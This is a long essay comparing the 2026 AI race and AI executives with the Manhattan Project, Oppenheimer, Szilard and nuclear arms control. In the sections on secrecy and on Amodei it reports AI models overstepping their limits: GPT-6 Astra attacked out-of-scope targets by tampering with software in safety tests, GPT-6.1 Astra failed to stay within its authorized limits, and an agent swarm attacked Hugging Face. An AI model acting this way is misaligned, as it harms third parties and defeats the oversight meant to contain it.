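The restrictions now extend to who may use a model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers can use its full abilities in that field, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI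 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), a Reuters article citing the Wall Street Journal.

This weakens the contrast with the Manhattan Project but doesn't remove it. Within days of the decision, any newspaper reader could learn the name of the shelved model, when OpenAI had meant to release it, and roughly what was wrong with it. Readers cannot use the model or check the tests, but in 1944 even the existence of Los Alamos was a secret.

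The Smyth Report is a closer match for this partial openness than wartime secrecy is. In both the report and a system card, the builder describes its own work and decides what to leave out. OpenAI withheld more in October, when it published 722 mathematical papers written by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported. Mathematicians can check the proofs but can't examine the system that wrote them.

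### Trade secrets, safety restrictions and state secrets

It is misleading to call all of this "secrecy", because the rules come from different authorities and carry very different penalties.

| | Trade secret | Safety restriction | State secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | The company | Usually the company | The government |
| Who may inspect | Staff and partners under contract, and a court in a lawsuit | Customers and testers the company selects | People with a clearance and a need to know |
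| Penalty | Dismissal or damages, and prison for theft | Loss of access for a user, and mainly embarrassment for a company that breaks its own rule | Prison, and death in the gravest cases |

A company's training method is usually a trade secret. A rival who steals it can go to prison, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI secrets. But a rival who works out the same method independently may use and publish it. Independent discovery is a much weaker defence for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had gathered much of his information from encyclopedias. The government dropped the case when it became clear how much was already public.

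OpenAI chose to limit Astra's cyber abilities for safety, and it let the UK government's AI Security Institute test the model before release with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Groves would never have allowed an outside body to publish such a finding. But the institute's report came out almost four weeks after the rollout began, so most early customers could not have taken it into account.

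OpenAI had more than one reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. When a company says it is keeping something secret for safety, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is also protecting its lead or hiding a fault. The wartime Army had the same advantage over Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work within the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These promises will be worth more if the evaluators can publish bad results without the companies' permission.

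## How like the race against Nazi Germany is the AI race?

Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, especially the refugees from Europe, did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. Germany never came close. Its scientists gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, but the Allies took about two more years to become fairly sure of this. The Manhattan Project therefore had no real German competitor for most of its existence, whereas AI companies have real competitors and can see a good deal of what they are doing.

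### What the scientists feared and what Germany was doing

Germany was a plausible rival. As Martin and Halina point out, it had been the centre of modern physics before the war, and the Allies assumed it had a head start. Rhodes was wrong, though, to tell Patel that the Germans knew of fission a year or more before anyone else in the West began thinking about it. The news was in foreign journals within weeks, and Rhodes himself describes physicists everywhere seizing on it.

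American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote to Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before any American bomb would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany, but he assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The argument also supported his case to Bush for speeding up the American work, but his fear seems to have been genuine.

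In the same year, the Germans made the opposite decision. They knew a bomb was possible in principle, but thought it would take an immense effort that Germany could not manage and that probably nobody else could either. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* notes that they continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's history of the German project, blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. In the spring of 1945 the physicists were still working in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-western Germany, on an experimental reactor that never sustained a chain reaction.

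### When the Allies found out

Rhodes told Patel that only a spy could have discovered how far the Germans had got, and that "we didn't have that". The Americans had no spy there, but the British had Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at the scientific publisher Springer, who sent them information from inside Germany. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its officers could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, far more easily than they would have expected if Germany were building a bomb, and they saw no sign of the factories it would need.

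In January 1944 Groves wrote to a British field marshal that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but could not treat the conclusion as final while any evidence pointed the other way. The next month Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of them again in June, he said it *had been* in a race.

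The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, seizing papers, laboratories and physicists. It also tested river water for radioactivity, a possible sign of a reactor cooled by the river. In late November 1944, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Some officials were still nervous. In December an American agent, the former baseball catcher Moe Berg, took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if a German bomb seemed close.

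Groves was not fully satisfied that Germany had no atomic bomb until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their uranium in the spring of 1945. His caution was reasonable, given the consequences of a mistake. But he wanted proof that something did not exist, and nobody could have given him that without occupying Germany.

### Why the work went on

By 1944 the bomb had other purposes. Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that their thinking about the programme would change if they planned to use the bomb on Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis.

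*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Joseph Rotblat published in 1985, describes the reasons his colleagues gave him for continuing to work on the bomb. The most common was curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

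This is one man's recollection after 40 years, and it may be unfair to people who didn't know. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, commented below Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working. But everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, so ignorance can't explain why they kept working after that. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the surrender. A group in Chicago did petition against using the bomb, but the work continued.

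### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had gone to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. He realized that year that fission might make a bomb possible, and he spent months deciding whether to work on it. He told Martin Sherwin, one of Oppenheimer's biographers, in a 1989 interview that he had consulted his old professor in Poland in August 1939 (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Nuclear Museum). The professor said he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience.

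Rotblat had also gone to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, but she was too ill to travel. He returned to England without her days before Germany invaded and never saw her again. She died in the Holocaust. Poland's rapid defeat persuaded him to propose to Chadwick, in November, that they investigate a bomb. He hoped Britain could use the threat of one to deter Hitler.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and was soon unhappy there. In March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, warned him of a future arms race between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much the bomb was costing the Americans, even though nobody was bombing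 their factories. He came to doubt that Germany could build one, although he still worried that its scientists might find a shortcut.

Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to fly to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the rules. He could show that dates the agents had recorded were false. The officers let him go on condition that he told nobody why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books they threatened to arrest him if he did. The reason he gave instead was that he was worried about his wife, which was also true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

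Rhodes's date for Rotblat's departure, May 1945, is therefore more than four months too late. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* and Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Andrew Brown's biography of Rotblat, both support the earlier date. Wellerstein also mixed up the chronology in his 2012 post and corrected himself in a footnote. The mistake seems easy to make, perhaps because the story is simpler if Rotblat left when the war was won.

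It is less clear when Chadwick gave him the news. Rotblat told Sherwin it was October, and Sherwin questioned this because Alsos had not yet found its evidence. The Department of Energy says November. The New York Review's contributor, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat shortly before Rotblat died, connects the news with the Strasbourg papers, which would date it to late November at the earliest. But October is possible, since British intelligence had doubted the German project for nearly a year.

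Brown also questions whether Rotblat left entirely of his own accord. According to Wellerstein, Brown argues that Groves was angry that French scientists attached to the project wanted to return to Paris and see Frédéric Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat, however, told Sherwin that Chadwick was unhappy about his request to leave and expected trouble with the Americans. But Rotblat's memory was not perfect. He wrote that a box containing all his papers vanished on the way home, yet an archive in Cambridge holds many of his papers from Los Alamos.

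Both accounts may be partly true. Chadwick could have disliked the request and still found it convenient. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves, and Rotblat said that the intelligence about Germany convinced him to leave. He left when his one reason for joining no longer applied, but he knew this only because Chadwick had access to secret reports that most people at Los Alamos never saw.

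### Does any fear about AI compare?

Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that the Nazi threat had "lit a fire" under the people building the bomb, and that worries about AI "don't quite reach that scale". They doubted that such worries ever could, because AI is a much less specific technical project than the bomb.

Since then, people in the field have expressed fears at least as large. Eric Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, lists several in his Common Dreams essay, including a joint statement by researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But these are fears of the technology itself. Unlike the fear of a German bomb, which was a reason to hurry, the fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down.

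The worry that a hostile state will build advanced AI first most closely resembles the physicists' fear, but Martin and Halina's point about specificity still applies. Compton could say that losing would mean German atomic bombs falling on Allied cities. It is much harder to say what China would have on the day it won the AI race, or what it could then do to the United States.

Ross asks much the same question: "win what, exactly?" He considers the original Manhattan Project a warning rather than a blueprint for the new one that the Energy Department called for in 2025. He argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project gathered momentum, and that nobody today can claim to face "an existential adversary". The first claim is correct, but only in hindsight. It shows that people can be badly mistaken about a race, but not that they were wrong to run it. American officials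 dispute the second claim, and Ross argues for it only briefly.

He also quotes selectively. To show that scientists had doubts from the start, he cites the 1940 memorandum by Frisch and Peierls, which warned that a bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable as a weapon. But the same memorandum says that Germany might get the bomb, and that Britain should therefore start producing one as quickly as possible, even if it never meant to attack with it.

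Ross advises against accelerating, quoting two physicians who campaigned against the Cold War arms race: "When racing toward a precipice, it is progress to stop." The advice is sound if everyone stops, and Ross does want a global effort to demilitarize technology, but it is less useful to a country or company that would be stopping alone.

### Was the bomb inevitable?

Patel asked Rhodes whether anyone would have built the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes thought it was "essentially inevitable", though it might have taken longer. He said that every country with the necessary industry began thinking about a bomb as soon as scientists announced the discovery of fission, naming France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan.

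This gives some support to AI executives who say that holding back would only give someone else the lead. Altman made that argument before OpenAI existed, when he e-mailed Musk in 2015 to propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

But of the countries Rhodes named as thinking about a bomb, only the United States had one by 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. Germany and Japan never built one. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the American government spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. He and Rhodes could both be right if physicists in peacetime would have developed the same weapon years later.

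Germany would not have taken the lead even if the Americans had held back in 1942. The Soviet Union, which came second, was partly responding to the United States. Its spies were reporting on the Western work, and Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually anyway, but the American project gave it a reason to hurry and some designs to steal.

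The AI companies have drawn one another into the race in a similar way. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to lead. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety. Each group wanted a more responsible company in the lead and added a competitor to the race. People who believed advanced AI was inevitable have probably brought it closer by acting on that belief, whether or not they were right.

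### Races that exist only in people's minds

WIRED took from Rhodes's book the lesson that an imagined race motivates people as strongly as a real one. Compton's memorandum is good evidence for this, since the fear in it could hardly have been stronger if Germany had really been about to build a bomb. Conversely, the Germans had a real rival in the United States, but it did not spur them on, because they didn't believe anyone else could succeed.

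Better information about a rival has failed to stop weapons programmes before. The British assessment of 1943 and the Alsos findings of 1944 did not slow the Manhattan Project. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand of its own. In both cases the correction came after the programme had acquired factories, budgets and new justifications.

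### How rivals can check on each other

The race between AI companies is real. They sell similar products to the same customers, and each can see much of what the others have achieved. When a company releases a model, its competitors can buy access and test it that day. They also learn from staff who change employers and from published spending plans.

AI companies know least about what their rivals have built but not released. Rivals learned from OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers that it had a powerful unreleased model, but not what else the model could do. A company in that position may assume the worst about its competitors, as Compton did. But it can quickly learn of a competitor's delay, as rivals did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Compton would have lost his argument for hurrying if he had been able to read about Germany's 1942 decision in a newspaper. A company that falls behind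 also loses customers and investors, and perhaps its independence. That is serious for its employees, but not comparable to what the refugees feared from Hitler.

The evidence is more mixed for the United States and China. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their strongest models, so Americans can run them on their own computers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on mathematics and programming. Within days, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one trading session. Many investors had underestimated a real rival, the opposite of Compton's mistake, and they found out because DeepSeek had published its work.

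Outsiders can learn little about secret models from published ones. Satellite photographs of a data centre and its power supply give a rough idea of how much computing it could do, but they don't show whether the chips are training a weapon or answering customers' questions. Alsos could look for radioactivity in a river because a working reactor can leave physical traces, but training a model leaves no such distinctive trace. American limits on selling advanced chips to China, in force since 2022, also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide what they have.

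An American official worried about a secret Chinese programme is therefore in much the same position as Groves in early 1944. The official can find evidence that such a programme is unlikely, but can't rule it out from a distance, and a cheaper method of training could make the usual signs unreliable. Groves found out only when Allied troops entered the German laboratories. In peacetime, inspectors could enter laboratories only if both governments agreed.

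## Do AI executives stand where Oppenheimer or Szilard stood?

Neither Altman nor Amodei is much like Oppenheimer in what he has the power to decide. Amodei does resemble Szilard, mainly when he asks for things that his own company cannot do. People who compare AI with the bomb often talk about Oppenheimer's character instead. The sociologist Thorpe (2023) suggests in *The author of 'Oppenheimer'* that they do so because his life offers "a human-scaled way to talk about an otherwise overwhelming topic". Comparing the men's powers is more useful, because knowing whether an executive shares Oppenheimer's ambition or remorse does little to show who can stop an AI model.

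### What Oppenheimer could decide

Oppenheimer ran one laboratory, where he chose the senior staff and decided which problems came first, as he did when the plutonium gun failed. But Groves had appointed him and could dismiss him, and the government owned the laboratory's inventions and its bombs. Oppenheimer did not fully control his timetable either. Truman had put off his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam until mid-July 1945, partly in the hope of having a test result by then. Oppenheimer later testified that he and Groves had been under great pressure to be ready and had bickered over the test date.

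Oppenheimer did have influence. In May 1945 the committee choosing Japanese targets met in his office for two days to discuss particular cities and the best height for the explosion. He, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley also made up the scientific panel that advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

The decision to use the bomb lay with Truman and his advisers, but it was less deliberate than the word suggests. On 1 June Stimson's committee on atomic policy recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Groves drafted the order in July, and Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it from Potsdam. Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. Truman used his authority most clearly on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when he forbade any further atomic attack without his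 express permission, an order nobody at Los Alamos could have given.

An AI chief executive can give the equivalent order for his own company's models. He raises the money, sets the release date and can cancel the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In War on the Rocks, Gibbons quotes two other experts who argue that releasing such an adaptable technology to the public has no nuclear parallel.

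The investment firm a16z, which backs AI and defence companies, published a thought experiment in which Oppenheimer heads a private company called McBombalds. He telephones to say that he and his board are "not comfortable" with using the bomb on Japanese cities, and that the government may have only conditional access to it. The story makes the company sound presumptuous, apparently on purpose. It also shows that AI executives have powers the real Oppenheimer lacked, including the right to refuse a customer.

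That power has limits inside the company too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without warning, and he returned within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Los Alamos staff had no comparable leverage, because no rival laboratory was offering them jobs.

### Is Groves or a contractor a closer match?

Much of an AI chief executive's work resembles General Groves's job more than Oppenheimer's. Groves controlled the budget, chose the sites, hired the contractors and decided how much each worker could know. None of the historians who have replied to the executives makes this comparison, perhaps because it implies little praise or criticism. The match is imperfect because Groves answered to Stimson and Marshall and never had to find investors or customers.

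Tooze comes closest to comparing AI executives to contractors. He writes that the main actors in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those behind the bomb were scientists, soldiers and officials. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who in his account tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming.

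Tooze does not say that Altman or Amodei is simply a contractor of this kind. He finds it very odd that the heads of two leading AI companies have publicly asked for limits on the pace of their own industry. He says even Stanley Kubrick, who directed the nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove*, would not have imagined a headline about missile makers clashing with Wall Street over nuclear safety.

A contractor such as DuPont could turn down the work, but once it accepted, it had no say over the weapon. AI executives have a combination of powers that nobody in the Manhattan Project had. They control the work as Groves did, own the product through their companies, and can withhold it, a power that belonged to the President in 1945.

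The columnist in Mint objects to the Oppenheimer comparison on different grounds, describing Altman as a businessman with a first-rate eye for technical talent. But finding and keeping talented people was also a large part of Oppenheimer's job, which weakens the objection.

### How scientists tried to prevent a surprise attack

Szilard began lobbying against using the bomb before it existed. In March 1945 Einstein signed a letter introducing Szilard to Roosevelt, who died in April before the two could meet. The White House sent Szilard to see James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, in South Carolina on 28 May. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's wish to help make policy put him off.

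James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined the Chicago laboratory on condition that he could one day put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. On 11 June he and six colleagues, including Szilard, completed the Franck Report. According to Conant in Alta, it argued that the United States would lose support around the world if it launched a surprise attack, and would set off an arms race because other countries would soon have the bomb too. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration, followed by an ultimatum to Japan.

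The report objected mainly to a surprise attack. It allowed that the United States might use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the American public and the United Nations approved. Martin and Halina slightly overstate its position when they write that it urged the government not to use the bomb militarily at all.

Franck took the report to Washington with Compton, but Stimson was away, so they left it with an aide. Compton added a note saying that the report did not account for the lives a quick end to the war might save. It is not clear that Stimson ever read the report.

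The scientific panel met at Los Alamos on 16 June to consider whether a demonstration could work. Oppenheimer wrote to Stimson for all four members that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In the same document, he wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. That disclaimer does not fit well with the panel's recommendation, because whether to bomb a city without warning is a political and military question. In practice, it weakened the case for listening to the scientists in Chicago, who had answered that question differently.

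In July Szilard organized his petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to consider the moral responsibility involved. Szilard also sent the petition to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer refused to let it circulate. Edward Teller wrote to Szilard that making the weapon did not give scientists a responsibility to say how to use it. He later claimed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of signing.

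Szilard submitted the petition through official channels so that nobody could accuse him of breaking the security rules. Groves received it in late July, held it until 1 August, and then sent it to Stimson's office while Truman was still in Germany. Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it.

Conant says that Oppenheimer was in the minority, because most of the project's scientists insisted that they understood the bomb and its dangers better than anyone else. There is little evidence that most did. On 12 July Compton arranged a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago. Only 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The most popular choice, at 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That could mean an attack on an empty harbour or on a city,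 so either side could claim those votes. Nobody held such a poll at Los Alamos, where Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide.

### The loss of Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war Oppenheimer became the government's most prominent scientific adviser. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee from 1947 to 1952. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and he and five other members warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Teller and some Air Force officials never forgave Oppenheimer's opposition.

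In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to deny Oppenheimer access to secrets, and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him he could resign as a consultant or face a hearing. Oppenheimer chose the hearing. For nearly four weeks in April and May 1954, a three-man board heard testimony about his former Communist friends and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers could not see many of the documents that the commission's lawyer used against him.

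The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June 1954 the commission agreed four to one, with Henry Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report, dissenting. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the next day anyway. The hearing was closed, but the commission published the transcript in June, so American Heritage is fair to call the proceedings a public humiliation. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

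These dates do not fit well with Conant's warning to Altman that the government soon drops an inventor once it has the invention. The government owned the bomb from the start, and it kept Oppenheimer as an adviser for years after Hiroshima. It got rid of him after he opposed another weapon it wanted. A more accurate warning for Altman would be that officials may tolerate an expert only until he gets in their way. AI companies have some protection that Oppenheimer lacked, because models go out of date quickly and a government that broke with one company would need another to keep up.

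Bird was more concerned with the effect on other scientists. He and Sherwin wrote in their biography that after 1954 scientists knew they could serve the state only as experts on narrow technical questions. This lesson applies less to AI researchers, most of whom do not need government clearance to work or speak. In a July 2023 PBS interview, Bird said of the "atomic fire" Oppenheimer had given the world that "the story is not finished". The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, brought up AI and suggested that people now worry less about new technologies than Oppenheimer and Einstein worried about the bomb.

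AI researchers have also borrowed a remark from Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing. According to Conant, Geoffrey Hinton used to answer questions about working on dangerous technology by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Hinton had stopped doing this by 2023. Oppenheimer was explaining why his objections to the hydrogen bomb had faded in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. His answer, given under hostile questioning, described how scientists behave, so it is a poor justification for behaving that way.

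It is less certain that Oppenheimer said his other famous line. Conant writes that he quoted the Bhagavad Gita, "Now I have become Death, destroyer of worlds", beneath the Trinity cloud, but Wellerstein doubts that he did. Live Science's *Who was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* says only that Oppenheimer *recalled* greeting the cloud with a line from the Gita. In a 1965 television programme, Oppenheimer said that he had remembered the line, which does not mean he spoke it. His brother Frank, who was with him at the test, thought they had just said, "It worked."

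### Who controls the use of AI in 2026?

Martin and Halina accept only one likeness, that technical specialists' views on how a technology should be used "often hold little sway" with the people who decide. This describes 1945 well. How well it describes 2026 depends on whether the specialist runs the company and whether the question is about releasing a model or using it.

Employees of AI companies are in the position most similar to that of the Chicago scientists. On 28 July 2026 some of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for a way to slow AI down. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that two non-profit groups supported the letter and that it drew more than 1,300 signatures, compared with 1,100 in other reports. Oppenheimer could keep Szilard's petition from his staff, and Groves could keep it from the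 President, but no executive could keep the employees' letter from either because it was on a public website.

The letter may have had some influence, because Amodei took up its title in September and linked to it. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two other reasons for his change of mind. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now argued that an extra year or two would give researchers time to make the models much safer.

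Amodei has also used his own authority to slow Anthropic's AI development, whereas Oppenheimer could only argue with Groves about the date of the Trinity test. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that this moved the start from November to January, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next one, and moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety work.

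This delay shows that Martin and Halina's comparison does not hold for executives before release. It is weaker evidence that executives will use their power when they have a lot to lose, because it lasted only six weeks and the company chose the length itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* pictures Amodei at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, ahead of Anthropic's expected share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

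This conflict of interest has a nuclear precedent. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson. Wilson describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned in public for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Amodei may resemble these experts more than he resembles Oppenheimer. But his financial interest in AI is public knowledge, and he has far more direct control over the technology than a consultant had.

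Once a company has released a model, it can be much less certain of controlling how people use it. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, credits Amodei with resisting the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for military targeting without a human involved. But he quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, a military system using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets as the Pentagon planned for a possible strike on Iran. Even if a company insists on human approval, officers decide how carefully to check the targets. Marcus assumes that people approved the ones Maven suggested, but doubts that they can check them properly when AI proposes 80 an hour.

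Anthropic had a legal remedy that the Chicago scientists lacked. Zvi reports in *AI #162* that on 26 March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, although the judge delayed the order for seven days. In 1945 Szilard could not have gone to court without revealing the secret he had sworn to keep.

Companies that let customers download a model's weights have much less control over how it is used. Once people have the weights on their own computers, the company cannot take them back, and its views have about as little influence on their use as the Franck Report had on the use of the bomb. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organizations published a letter calling for wider use of downloadable models.

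### What Amodei shares with Szilard

Szilard pressed for the bomb because he feared a hostile state would build it first, and later pressed for restraint. Amodei gives a similar reason for building AI, writing that authoritarian states must not build it first, while asking for a slower pace. Both men also worried about theft. In 1936 Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Information reports that Amodei used computers disconnected from the internet to write early OpenAI memos and feared being kidnapped in China.

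Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asked why Szilard, Oppenheimer and others kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and searched Rhodes's book for their reasons. He found them "eerily similar" to the arguments of AI developers, and concluded that superintelligent AI will very probably be built if it is possible. One case cannot support such a confident forecast. His question also exaggerates what most of the bomb's builders believed during the war. Tooze points out that fears of total catastrophe entered the arms race only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Szilard's petition warned of ruined cities, whereas Amodei talks about the collapse of civilization.

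AI executives differ from Szilard most in their power. Szilard was a senior physicist at Chicago, but he commanded nobody outside his own small group. In 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but Stimson refused to sign it. Szilard could write letters, collect signatures and ask famous friends for introductions, but he could have stopped only his own work. Amodei (2026), by contrast, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he and his colleagues "would stop" if they ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

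But Amodei can act alone only within his own company. He could admit outside evaluators to Anthropic without asking anyone, but his other proposals, for agreements among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, depend on people he does not control. Altman supported him and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the proposal as Cold War thinking. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compares this to Oppenheimer's conflict with Truman. Szilard's meeting with Byrnes is a closer match, since Byrnes also cared more about the rival power than about the long-term danger.

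Since then Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would let regulators block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar says this is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Zvi raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the industry on safety, and that this pushes other companies to race too. Szilard's 1939 letter also helped start the work he later tried to restrain. Amodei can still slow Anthropic, but by 1945 the Army controlled the bomb project and Szilard could not slow it.

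## Does the history of nuclear control offer a model for AI?

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for controlling AI worldwide. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects it so that nobody diverts it to weapons. It has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers down to nine, but it has never controlled the weapons of the leading ones. The one serious attempt to do that, in 1946, failed within a year.

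### What Altman asked for

Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows Altman responding to Senator Dick Durbin, who had asked how an international body could get authority over everyone who builds AI. Durbin did not think nuclear examples would help, because the government had been involved in nuclear work "from day one". Altman admitted that his idea sounded naive, but said, "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought it could work because few chips are advanced enough for AI models and the United States has power over the companies involved.

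When Senator Lindsey Graham brought up China, Altman said that control did not have to come from a world organization, as long as the rules had "global effect". He seems to have had in mind standards that America would set and other countries would have reasons to adopt. Six days later he and two colleagues went further on OpenAI's website, proposing an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This authority would be stronger than the IAEA, the model he had named, because the IAEA cannot order a country to shut down a reactor.

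Durbin's objection is weaker than it sounds, because private firms own many of the reactors the IAEA inspects. The agency makes its agreements with governments, which then require the companies on their territory to admit inspectors. A government can open AI companies to inspection in the same way without having built the technology, but only if it is willing to.

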